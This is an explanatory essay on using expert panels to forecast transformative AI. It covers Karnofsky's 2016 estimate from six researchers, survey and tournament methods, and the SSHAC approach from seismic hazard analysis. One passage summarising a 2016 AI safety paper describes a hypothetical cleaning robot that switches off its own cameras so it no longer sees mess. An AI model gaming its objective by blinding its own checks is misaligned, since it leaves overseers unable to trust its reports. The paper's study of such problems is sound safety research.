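# Using expert panels to judge how close machine learning is to transformative AI

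## What are expert panels on transformative AI meant to find out?

An expert panel on transformative AI is a group of people, most with technical knowledge of AI, chosen to judge how soon AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Funders, governments and researchers want that judgement because their plans would be very different if the change were ten years away rather than a hundred. Panel members don't know the answer, so they usually give probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance within twenty years.

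An expert panel has to judge how far machine learning will go and what researchers would still have to add to it. A programmer using machine learning gives the computer many examples of a task instead of writing rules for it. She also supplies a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model, step by step, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress, does this with very large models made of many layers. By 2016 researchers had used it to recognise images, transcribe speech and beat a top professional at Go, and they now use it to build systems that write software and hold conversations.

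### What counts as transformative

Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one is that transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI meets if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

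- Systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- Systems that could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

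Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. The description about jobs concerns what systems can do, so a laboratory could in principle test for it as soon as a system was ready, whereas historians might need decades to settle whether the world had changed enough to meet the rough definition.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when society measurably changes. These stages can be far apart. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the delay may be shorter for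 AI. But a computer scientist and an economist could still give dates fifteen years apart and both be right, if one is dating the capability and the other its effect on the economy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related but narrower idea, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work. "Nearly all" is vague, so each study sets its own threshold, and a date for AGI means little without it. In a 2016 review of the evidence on timing for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser proposed a threshold for a similar idea, "high-level machine intelligence". The machine had to match the median worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial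 system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Muehlhauser's cost limit is 2,000 times higher.

A system could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such an AI might do this well enough to make technology advance as fast as it did in the industrial revolution, yet be unable to run a hotel, negotiate a contract or teach a class of ten-year-olds. It would then transform the world while falling short of any reasonable threshold for AGI. An AGI could also fail to be transformative, at least under the rough definition, if it stayed inside the company that built it or cost too much to use. Karnofsky wanted the broader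 term partly because it leaves many routes open, only some of which involve copying most of what a human brain does. Other things equal, transformative AI would arrive earlier if there were more routes to it.

### Why the question goes to experts

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, but there have been only two transitions of this size in about 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That is one every 5,000 years, or a 0.4 percent chance in any given twenty. Counting only the last 300 years, which contain one of them, raises the figure to nearly 7 percent. The historical record gives no basis for choosing between these windows, and neither figure takes machine learning into account. Karnofsky drew the more modest lesson that such transitions do happen, and that each one arguably made the next more likely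 by speeding up innovation.

Muehlhauser put very little weight on computing power, which was long the favourite trend for predicting when transformative AI would arrive. Forecasters estimated how much computation a human brain does, then worked out when a computer of that power would become affordable. The estimates he had seen for the brain differed by many orders of magnitude, and the resulting dates ran from "already" to 2087. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to also expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build tiny robots that fend for themselves outdoors.

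Better trends exist now. The evaluation group METR tracks how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, measured by the time it takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace since. But even if the trend continues and agents can finish month-long software projects by some given date, that doesn't tell us whether they could do everything a human scientist does. Somebody still has to decide what point on the trend counts as transformative. The case for asking people who build AI is that deciding this well requires knowing what current systems fail at, why they fail, and whether the methods now in use are likely to fix it.

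AI researchers have technical knowledge, but predicting the field's progress also takes forecasting skill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, described its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Only 7.6 percent of them said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Forecasting skill includes looking for comparable cases, attaching numbers to hunches and revising them often, and people get better at it when they find out how their predictions turned out. Researchers get that kind of feedback on an experiment within days, but almost never on a twenty-year prediction. The date also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and war, and researchers may know no more about these than other people who follow the news.

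Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, but few of them know machine learning from the inside. Sarma and colleagues saw no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more on questions about AGI. There is some evidence on nearer-term questions, but it is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared the two groups on 38 questions about AI and other global risks and found them about equally accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at AI alone over the previous eighteen months and found that both groups had underestimated progress, superforecasters more than AI experts. This result favors technical knowledge, but it comes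 from a single period of very fast progress, in which anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is a one-off survey. Grace and colleagues contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and in October 2023 got answers from 2,778 of them, or 15 percent. Each person answered a subset of the questions alone. A survey of this size shows how widely opinion in a field varies, but it is weaker at showing whether anyone has changed their mind. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 in the previous year's survey, and by 2047 in this one. Because the survey had expanded from two venues to six, Grace and colleagues had to check whether respondents from the added venues thought differently from the rest, and they found little difference.

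A standing panel mostly removes that worry, because the same people answer each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design of one that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. However, members of a standing panel may drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

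The experts don't have to talk to each other in either case. Karnofsky suspected that most survey respondents answered off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. A deliberative meeting is meant to address this by having a small group work through the open technical problems together before anyone settles on a number, as six researchers did for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Members can learn about areas outside their own and find out whether they disagree about facts or only about words. The drawbacks are that few people have the time, and those who do may talk each other into the same mistake. Muehlhauser suggested a more formal variant, a Delphi exercise, in which participants typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

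A forecasting tournament is distinctive because it scores its participants. The organisers fix in advance the rules for deciding how each question turned out, and reward people whose probabilities prove accurate. Discussion is optional. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the 38 questions above, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through what Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe as a four-stage deliberative process, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The incentive for persuasive reasoning matters because some questions, such as one about human extinction from AI by 2100, will not come due in time to score anyone.

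### Reading the numbers

Suppose five panel members put the probability that transformative AI arrives within twenty years at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 percent. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 20 percent. The mean is 33 percent because the 90 percent answer raises it. Reports on panels mostly quote medians for this reason, although a median doesn't show that one member answered 90 percent.

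Suppose the panel member who gave transformative AI a 20 percent chance has also given a 20 percent chance to fifty other events over the years. If about ten of them happened, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often events occur. If twenty-five happened, her estimates were too low, because those events occurred half the time. Calibration describes many forecasts taken together, so whether transformative AI arrives by the forecast date can't confirm or refute her 20 percent. Calibration is also only one part of accuracy. A forecaster who says 20 percent about everything is perfectly calibrated if a fifth of those events happen, but the forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

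Many panels ask for a timeline instead, a probability distribution over dates. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey was 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. Here "median" can mean the year at which the probability reaches one half, or the expert in the middle of the group, and often it means both at once. Conditions attached to the question are easy to lose as well. In spring 2026 the median expert on the standing panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050. So the experts did not give even odds by 2050. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, and even odds come somewhat later, between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying two medians is only approximate, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other.)

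The event in that forecast is also unusual because the panel's own future opinion determines whether it has happened. This is a practical way to resolve a vague question, but it mixes three questions that a reader of any panel should keep separate. The first is what experts believe, which a good sample and clear wording can come close to answering. The second is what they would believe if each had studied the problem in detail and knew what the others know. Karnofsky was after this when he took the six researchers' views as his best available approximation to those of "maximally informed people". A more general name for this ideal is the informed technical community, an imaginary body of all qualified experts with detailed knowledge of the issue. The third is whether either belief is true. A perfect sample can record a mistake that a whole field shares, and months of careful study may not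 remove it. When Sarma and colleagues looked in early 2026, no forecasts of AGI had been resolved, so forecasters' accuracy could be judged only from their record on nearer-term questions and an argument about how far skill on those carries over to AGI.

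## How did a meeting of six researchers in 2016 lead to a 10 percent estimate?

In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He was deciding how high AI should rank among Open Philanthropy's priorities. He had first looked for an answer in surveys, but he relied most on evidence from a small group of machine learning researchers, initially three and later six, who were listing what AI still couldn't do. The six met once at Open Philanthropy's offices, though most of the work happened before and after that meeting.

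### The trouble with surveys

He thought the most useful survey was a 2014 one by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, because most of the others had questioned people who weren't AI scientists, or enthusiasts for human-level AI, or whoever was easy to reach. Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to Muehlhauser, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, and the means were 2034, 2072 and 2168.

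The survey alone would have supported Karnofsky's 10 percent estimate. By either the median or the mean, the scientists gave a 10 percent chance that something mostly harder to build than transformative AI would exist within twenty years. But he had major reservations about every survey so far, including this one, mainly because he thought people were answering off the cuff.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, tells forecasters to break a hard question into parts they can estimate. The notes to Karnofsky's post on Open Philanthropy's website quote his example of a lonely Londoner who wanted to know how many women in the city might suit him. The man started with the population and multiplied by the share who were women, then by the share who were single, of the right age, and so on, which left about 26 people. A scientist could approach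 machine intelligence the same way, by listing the abilities that machines still lack and estimating how long each will take, but few people do that for a questionnaire.

Karnofsky also complained that people who agree to answer questions about advanced AI may be unusually excited about it, which would make their dates too early. Their dates could also be too late if they extrapolated from past progress and overlooked how fast the field was growing. Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had just committed $1 billion. One prominent researcher thought industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s. Respondents also had to guess about branches of AI they didn't know, and could be too hopeful or too gloomy about them.

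His last objection was to averaging. Suppose 5 of 100 respondents work on a method so general that it could produce transformative AI largely by itself. Those five see a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and everyone else sees 5 percent. The mean is about 7 percent and the median is 5. If the five know something the others don't, both figures are far too low. But the five may be too enthusiastic about their own method, a problem Karnofsky had just raised. Nobody could tell which is true from the survey answers alone, though someone who talked with the five at length might, if they could judge the technical arguments or knew someone who could.

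### The advisors and their list

Karnofsky was friends with such people. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, and Jacob Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford. He had met them through GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, and through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Amodei and Steinhardt were already science advisors when Open Philanthropy wrote its first report on AI risk in 2015, which called the timing of high-level machine intelligence "highly uncertain". In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls that his view of the timing shifted significantly during 2015, so he had probably formed much of it before the six researchers met.

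The estimate depended a good deal on how general the next advances in AI would be. Karnofsky distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. If every function needs its own algorithm, a program that reads scientific papers well would be little help to someone building a program that picks good research questions, and AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights. If instead a few algorithms, slightly adapted, carry out most functions in human brains, and perhaps in machines, a handful of breakthroughs could bring progress almost everywhere at once. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and the state of AI research were compatible with both possibilities.

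Recent progress had moved Karnofsky somewhat towards the second. Besides its successes in speech recognition and Go, deep learning had cut the error rate in a standard image recognition contest from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained human. DeepMind had used a single learning method to reach human-like scores on many Atari games without tuning it for each one. According to the notes to the post, however, it trained a separate copy of the system on each game. Karnofsky thought it was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

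These examples weren't a neutral sample. Daniel Dewey, who later ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, compiled them according to the technical advisors' sense of what had impressed or surprised researchers. One of the speech recognition results came from a team that included Amodei. This criterion excluded some popular favourites, such as self-driving cars and IBM's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which hadn't surprised researchers. But people who work on deep learning were likely to find its successes significant.

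For several months before the post appeared, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had been writing a document on "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do, but that researchers hadn't yet reproduced in machines. They also discussed research that might lead to progress on each problem. To get wider input, Open Philanthropy invited them to its offices with three more early-career researchers, from universities and companies, whom Karnofsky doesn't name. All six were still revising the document together when he published the post.

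Muehlhauser had described a simpler version of this method. A forecaster lists what current systems lack, such as hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, and then guesses how soon, at the earliest, anyone could supply it all. He used such reasoning when he predicted that high-level machine intelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years, but admitted that he had seen nobody use much more than gut feeling to estimate the time. The six researchers had the advantage of checking each other's lists and knowing which lines of research were under way. Muehlhauser used his list as grounds for expecting a delay, whereas Karnofsky wanted to know whether the researchers could find any grounds strong enough to rule out transformative AI within twenty years.

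He thought laypeople, himself included, would do this badly. When he told the advisors which human abilities seemed hardest to copy, he generally found that they had thought about the question much further than he had. For example, he came to understand that a system with a good model of its problem and a way to evaluate possible solutions has little trouble producing ideas that people would call creative, even though creativity looks mysterious. Commentators had described the program that won at Go as creative.

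### What the researchers found

Karnofsky only outlines the group's conclusions and doesn't report individual views. The number of core problems wasn't clearly large, though he thought it highly possible that the group had missed many. A single solution might address several problems, and extensions of deep learning might address many of them. None clearly required a long series of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or new discoveries about the brain, though some could still turn out to be very hard. The group saw no reason to be confident that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, would delay the whole field.

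He contrasts this with growing meat from stem cells, where scientists could point to several difficult steps, some of them bound to be slow because the experiments and approval take so long.

Taken together, the researchers' own probabilities pointed to a 10 percent or greater chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Karnofsky doesn't give the wording of the question, the six answers, or how he combined them. If two people had said 40 percent and four had said 2 percent, the mean would be nearly 15 percent and the median 2 percent. If he used the mean, his description would fit that group as well as one in which all six said 15 percent.

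He himself put the probability at 10 percent or higher. He called this view moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would reach the same conclusion. He was highly confident that such an investigation would arrive at no less than 1 percent. Both statements are predictions about what it would find, so he could be wrong about them even if transformative AI arrived within the forecast period. The forecast uses his more detailed definition of transformative AI.

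### From a list of problems to a probability

Karnofsky gives no formula for turning the list into a number, but a toy calculation shows why he cared how many problems there were and how much they overlapped. If transformative AI requires solving five unrelated problems, each with a 63 percent chance of being solved within twenty years, the chance that all five are solved in that time is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10 percent. With twenty such problems, the chance drops to about one in ten thousand. If the five overlap so much that two solutions would cover them all, it rises to about 40 percent. A short list of overlapping problems is therefore a reason to raise the estimate.

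An incomplete list of problems can make the estimate far too high. If five more problems of equal difficulty remain undiscovered, the same arithmetic gives 1 percent instead of 10 percent. Researchers tend to discover problems late, since a system often has to be quite good before anyone can see what is still wrong with it. On the other hand, transformative AI doesn't require every human ability, so some of the problems on the list, and some of those missing from it, may not need solving.

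Karnofsky also relied on the group's failure to find a clear obstacle. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the group was at spotting obstacles. Suppose someone is initially 90 percent sure that something will hold up transformative AI for more than twenty years. If researchers would notice such an obstacle nine times out of ten, and never report one that isn't there, then hearing that they found none should lower her confidence to 47 percent. If they would notice it only three times out of ten, she should still be 86 percent sure.

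Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for six early-career researchers in 2016. The field's early history isn't encouraging. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956 to 1973, when some of the best-informed people in the world expected progress that didn't come. Karnofsky concedes a substantial chance that he would have believed them. He adds that researchers have been fairly cautious since the 1970s, and that one period of overconfidence is a weak reason to dismiss today's forecasts. This seems a fair defence of researchers' honesty and judgement in general, but it does little to show that they can foresee obstacles.

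The argument is more persuasive as a reply to someone who wants a much lower number. To go below 10 percent, a sceptic has to be more than 90 percent sure that transformative AI won't arrive within twenty years, and Karnofsky could find nothing in the surveys, the trends or the technical discussions to support that much confidence. But the lack of a good case for 3 percent doesn't justify 10, because a believer could just as easily demand a good reason for going below 30.

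Karnofsky expected this objection because he had criticised similar reasoning in the past. Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for the argument that a vast enough payoff justifies acting on a tiny probability that no one can disprove. He answered that his investigation could have led him to a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisors had given lower estimates. He also gave other technologies lower probabilities. He put the chance that stem-cell meat would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5 percent or less, and gave the same estimate for an extremely effective cancer drug that worked against many kinds of tumour, leaving aside cases where AI was the main cause.

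These comparisons show that he wasn't giving 10 percent to everything that sounded exciting. They are less useful for detecting hidden obstacles. Stem-cell meat scored badly because biologists understood the task well enough to name its slow steps. If researchers in another field understood their task less well, they would name fewer slow steps, and the field would score better only because they knew less. Deep learning had strong recent results, which such a field would lack, but those results don't show how many steps remained.

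It's also unclear how much the list affected the researchers' numbers. Muehlhauser noticed in conversation that when he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that people's forecasts didn't depend on the reasons they gave, and acknowledged that this might be true of his own. If so, the six researchers might have given similar probabilities before they listed anything. Asking for their probabilities both before and after they made the list would have helped settle this, but Karnofsky reports only one set.

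### How far others could check it

Karnofsky acknowledges that outsiders had little reason to be convinced, because his view rested on many undocumented conversations. For its earlier work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy had published notes from talks in 2014 with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. For the 2016 estimate, readers had to trust his judgement that the advisors were strong researchers, knew what was going on elsewhere in the field, and reported their colleagues' opinions accurately. The only way he could suggest for someone else to reach the same view was to become an expert or build equally close relationships with experts.

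He also acknowledged that his three main advisors were friends, relatively junior, and unrepresentative of AI researchers. The three people who joined them were early in their careers too, so the group had nobody who had spent decades watching promising methods stall. Being junior may have had some advantages, such as closeness to the newest work and less attachment to older approaches. Mostly, though, these were people who would take part. Karnofsky needed researchers who knew the cutting edge, were comfortable with probabilities, and would put a lot of time into speculative work that was unlikely to help their careers. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works as well, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes, so all three have since acquired a stake in the subject.)

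Open Philanthropy did test its thinking on people it knew less well. Karnofsky writes in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that his team asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The team made a particular effort to reach sceptics, but it met fewer strong ones than it expected and saw few signs that its conclusions were clearly unreasonable.

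This check was useful but weak. The conversations were confidential and often short, and they covered Open Philanthropy's plans and general views as well as its forecast. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the risks of advanced AI, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. "Not clearly unreasonable" is also an easy standard to meet, since a researcher who privately thought 3 percent might well let 10 percent pass. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced what he already thought.

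Karnofsky would have liked a much bigger exercise, in which leading researchers from many areas of AI would discuss the problems at length and perhaps finish with a Delphi exercise. Muehlhauser wanted one too, and proposed mixing people who had thought about the question for years with AI scientists whose survey answers had been far apart. This would have deliberately included people who disagreed, which the 2016 group, recruited around three friends, had no obvious way to do. Karnofsky doubted that leading researchers would give up the time, and thought it might take years to arrange even if they would, and the exercise didn't take place at that time. The companion post included a promise to bring more researchers into the discussion of timelines, but Open Philanthropy's best-known later work on the subject consists of long reports by its own staff.

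### What happened to the list

Karnofsky hoped that the six would publish their document and start a wider conversation, but he left the decision to them. No public version seems to have appeared. Open Philanthropy's October 2024 collection of its staff's most notable writings on AI includes the May 2016 post but no document on core open problems.

The unpublished document, which concerned what machines couldn't yet do, is easy to confuse with a paper from the following month about preventing accidents with capable machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems, and Steinhardt was one of its six authors. Karnofsky (2016), in a short post of the same title recommending the paper, says that four of the six were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. The paper illustrates the problems with an imaginary cleaning robot.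 The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, switch off its own cameras so that it no longer sees any mess, or try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop into a power socket. The other two problems are how to supervise a robot when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

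The loss is greater now than it was in 2016. With a dated list of what six researchers considered the main gaps in AI, anyone could test the method directly ten years later by checking how many gaps had closed, how many remained, and which serious difficulties the list had missed. Karnofsky's post names only unsupervised learning, one problem out of an unknown number, so we can infer very little about the rest. Researchers made much faster progress on unsupervised learning than he had feared, and developers now begin training language models by having them predict the next word in enormous amounts of unlabelled text.

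### How Open Philanthropy used the estimate

The estimate helped decide how Open Philanthropy's senior staff would spend their time. Karnofsky announced in the companion post that the organization would make a bigger bet on AI risk that year than on any other cause, mainly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, especially when it helps a new field of research grow, so he regarded something that might happen within twenty years as urgent. If he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a less prominent one.

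He didn't need a precise figure for this purpose. He believed the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that they more than made up for a 90 percent chance that the issue wouldn't matter within twenty years. At 5 percent the case would have been weaker but not obviously different in kind. At one in ten thousand it would have looked like the mugging he had warned against. The modest claim that a thorough investigation would find at least 1 percent is therefore more important than it looks next to the 10 percent estimate.

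The estimate soon became a working assumption. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, restated it as a greater than 10 percent chance by 2036, naming a year so that the date wouldn't keep moving. He said that a major criterion for choosing work was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about twenty years, but the original forecast was about transformative AI, a broader category. Dewey also attributed the figure to conversations with many AI researchers. Those conversations did happen, but Karnofsky had given more weight to his few close advisors. A listener in 2017 could easily have thought that the estimate had broader support than it did and referred to a more demanding event.

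Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, later called the estimate an "important plank" in the case for giving AI so much senior attention. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she says the question of timing came up again in 2018 and early 2019, when the organisation was planning a large increase in its giving and wanted a firmer basis than deferring to those earlier conversations. She had meant to write a fairly simple evaluation of the technical advisors' arguments, but it grew into a long report that instead estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone could afford it.

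Cotra's estimate for 2036 was between 12 and 15 percent. She considered this consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10 percent", which she says he had meant to be conservative. By late 2026, his figure looked even more conservative. Her estimate was lower than the best guesses of several colleagues and the 20 or 25 percent she had expected before she started.

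## What does it mean to estimate what fully informed experts would believe?

Karnofsky used six researchers as a stand-in for "maximally informed people". The most developed account of that idea comes from the engineers and seismologists who assess earthquake risk at nuclear power plants. Their method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), estimates the probability that shaking at a site will exceed various strengths in a given period. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that seismologists don't understand their causes well, and much of the input therefore has to come from expert judgement.

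In the 1980s two groups carried out such analyses for most of the nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute worked for the industry. The studies cost millions of dollars, shared many of their experts, and used methods that looked similar, yet the regulator's study gave higher hazard estimates. People blamed how the experts were questioned, how the analysts combined their answers, or the sponsors' biases, but nobody settled the matter. Robert Budnitz recalls the dispute in an appendix to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012).

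In 1993 the two sponsors and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), with Budnitz as chair. Its seven members soon gave up trying to work out which study was right. They concluded that differences between such studies usually came more from how analysts had used their experts than from the geology, so they wrote guidance on using experts.

### Whose views a panel represents

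Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarise that guidance in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. A panel should represent the centre, body and range of the interpretations that the informed technical community would have if all its members took part in the study. The centre is the best estimate, or median. The body is the shape of the distribution around it, where most of the probability lies, and the range covers the tails, out to the most extreme credible values.

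Budnitz and colleagues consider experts "informed" if they have the right training and experience and know the specific issue in depth. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reads SSHAC more strictly, counting experts as informed only if they have had full access to the study's data and taken part in all its discussions. By that standard, a distinguished seismologist who did not take part in the study is uninformed, though the commission stresses that this is not a criticism. Since almost no experts take part, the informed community that the panel represents is hypothetical. Panel members have to estimate what their colleagues would believe if they had done the same months of work.

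The committee did this because it believed, as a matter of public policy, that a regulator deciding whether a plant is safe should rely as far as possible on the judgement of the whole scientific community, rather than that of the few people who happened to sit on a panel. Budnitz and colleagues therefore treat the panel as a sample of that community.

Suppose seismologists in a survey put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at a site at 1 in 20,000. If they spent months studying trenches dug across a nearby fault, they would say 1 in 5,000. The real rate is 1 in 1,000, because of another fault that nobody has found. A good survey would measure their present opinion, 1 in 20,000, while a perfect SSHAC study would arrive at their informed opinion, 1 in 5,000, which is still only a fifth of the real rate.

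Whole groups of specialists have made mistakes of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that some early studies greatly underestimated earthquake hazard because the analysts left out the variation in how strongly the ground shakes. More discussion among people who all left it out might not have exposed the error.

### Four kinds of consensus

Experts can agree in several senses, and Budnitz and colleagues list four:

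1. Each expert believes in the same model, or the same value for a quantity.
2. Each expert believes in the same probability distribution for it.
3. All the experts agree that a particular composite distribution represents them as a group.
4. All the experts agree that a particular composite distribution represents the overall scientific community.

Suppose one panel member gives a fault a 2 percent chance of producing a large earthquake this century, and another gives it 30 percent. They may never agree about the fault, but they might agree that, after studying the evidence, about two-thirds of their colleagues would say 2 percent and a third would say 30. The composite then has a mean of about 11 percent. Neither of them believes that figure, but they don't have to, because they have agreed only on how to describe their field. This is the fourth kind of consensus, and the one SSHAC wants.

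Budnitz and colleagues call it potentially the easiest kind of agreement to reach. Agreement on the science may be impossible at any given time, and pressing for it could hide uncertainty that a regulator needs to see. The person running the panel tells members at the start that nobody wins or loses and that they needn't end up believing the same thing, so that they don't see continuing disagreement as failure. The committee's reviewers had the same concern. In the National Research Council's *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation* (1995), they asked SSHAC to remove "Consensus" from its draft's title and warned against creating an apparent consensus that the experts hadn't reached.

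### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

Budnitz and colleagues found that earlier studies had often mixed up three roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, usually her own. An evaluator weighs all the models against the data, regardless of who proposed them. An integrator describes the spread of views across the informed community. Someone who tries to do all three may defend her own model while believing she is describing the field.

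SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997) sets out four levels of study. At the lowest level, an analyst working alone reads the literature and estimates the community's distribution. The highest level, for the most contentious and complex issues, requires a panel run by a "technical facilitator/integrator", typically two or three people who together know the science, the hazard calculations and how to question experts. Panel members serve first as evaluators and then as integrators. Proponents come as guests to present their models and debate the panel.

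The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least three workshops in its two most demanding levels of study. The first identifies the issues that matter most to the result and the data relevant to them. In the second, proponents defend rival interpretations. In the third, the experts see how their draft judgements affect the calculated hazard and defend those judgements against challenge. When there is a panel, the facilitators also meet its members one at a time. Budnitz and colleagues add a rule that nobody in a discussion has fully understood an argument until she can explain it back to the person who made it, whether or not she agrees.

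Each panel member gives their own interpretation, says how uncertain they are about it, and estimates what the informed community's composite interpretation would be. The panel member who gave the fault a 2 percent chance might estimate 11 percent for the community. Giving her own interpretation makes her work through the evidence, without which her estimate of the community's view would be little more than hearsay. She bases that estimate partly on what she knows about her colleagues and the arguments that persuade them. The facilitators then combine the members' estimates of the community's view, with equal weights if the conditions for those hold, and take responsibility for the result.

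In classical expert elicitation, the questioner assumes that each expert already has an answer in mind, and keeps the experts apart so that they don't influence each other. In a SSHAC study, by contrast, evaluators become "experts" in the course of the project, as the commission puts it.

### One panelist in five, one expert in a hundred

One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Budnitz and colleagues use him as an example to explain what changes when a study aims to represent the expert community. They define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid, so a lone expert with a good argument is not an outlier.

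If a seismicity expert with an unusual view sits on a panel of five and the result has to represent that panel, his view gets 20 percent of the weight, and the facilitators can reduce it only by imposing their own judgement. If the result has to represent the wider community of experts, they can ask the panel how many of a hundred seismicity experts would agree with him. Everyone, perhaps even the man himself, may answer that he would be alone, in which case his weight falls to 1 percent.

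Suppose the other four members put the probability of such an earthquake at 1 in 1,000. If the outlier gets a weight of 20 percent, the average is about 20 percent, nearly all of it from him. If he gets a weight of 1 percent, the average is about 1.1 percent, which is still eleven times the others' estimate. When one person is certain of something that everyone else thinks very unlikely, that person's view can dominate the average even with a tiny weight.

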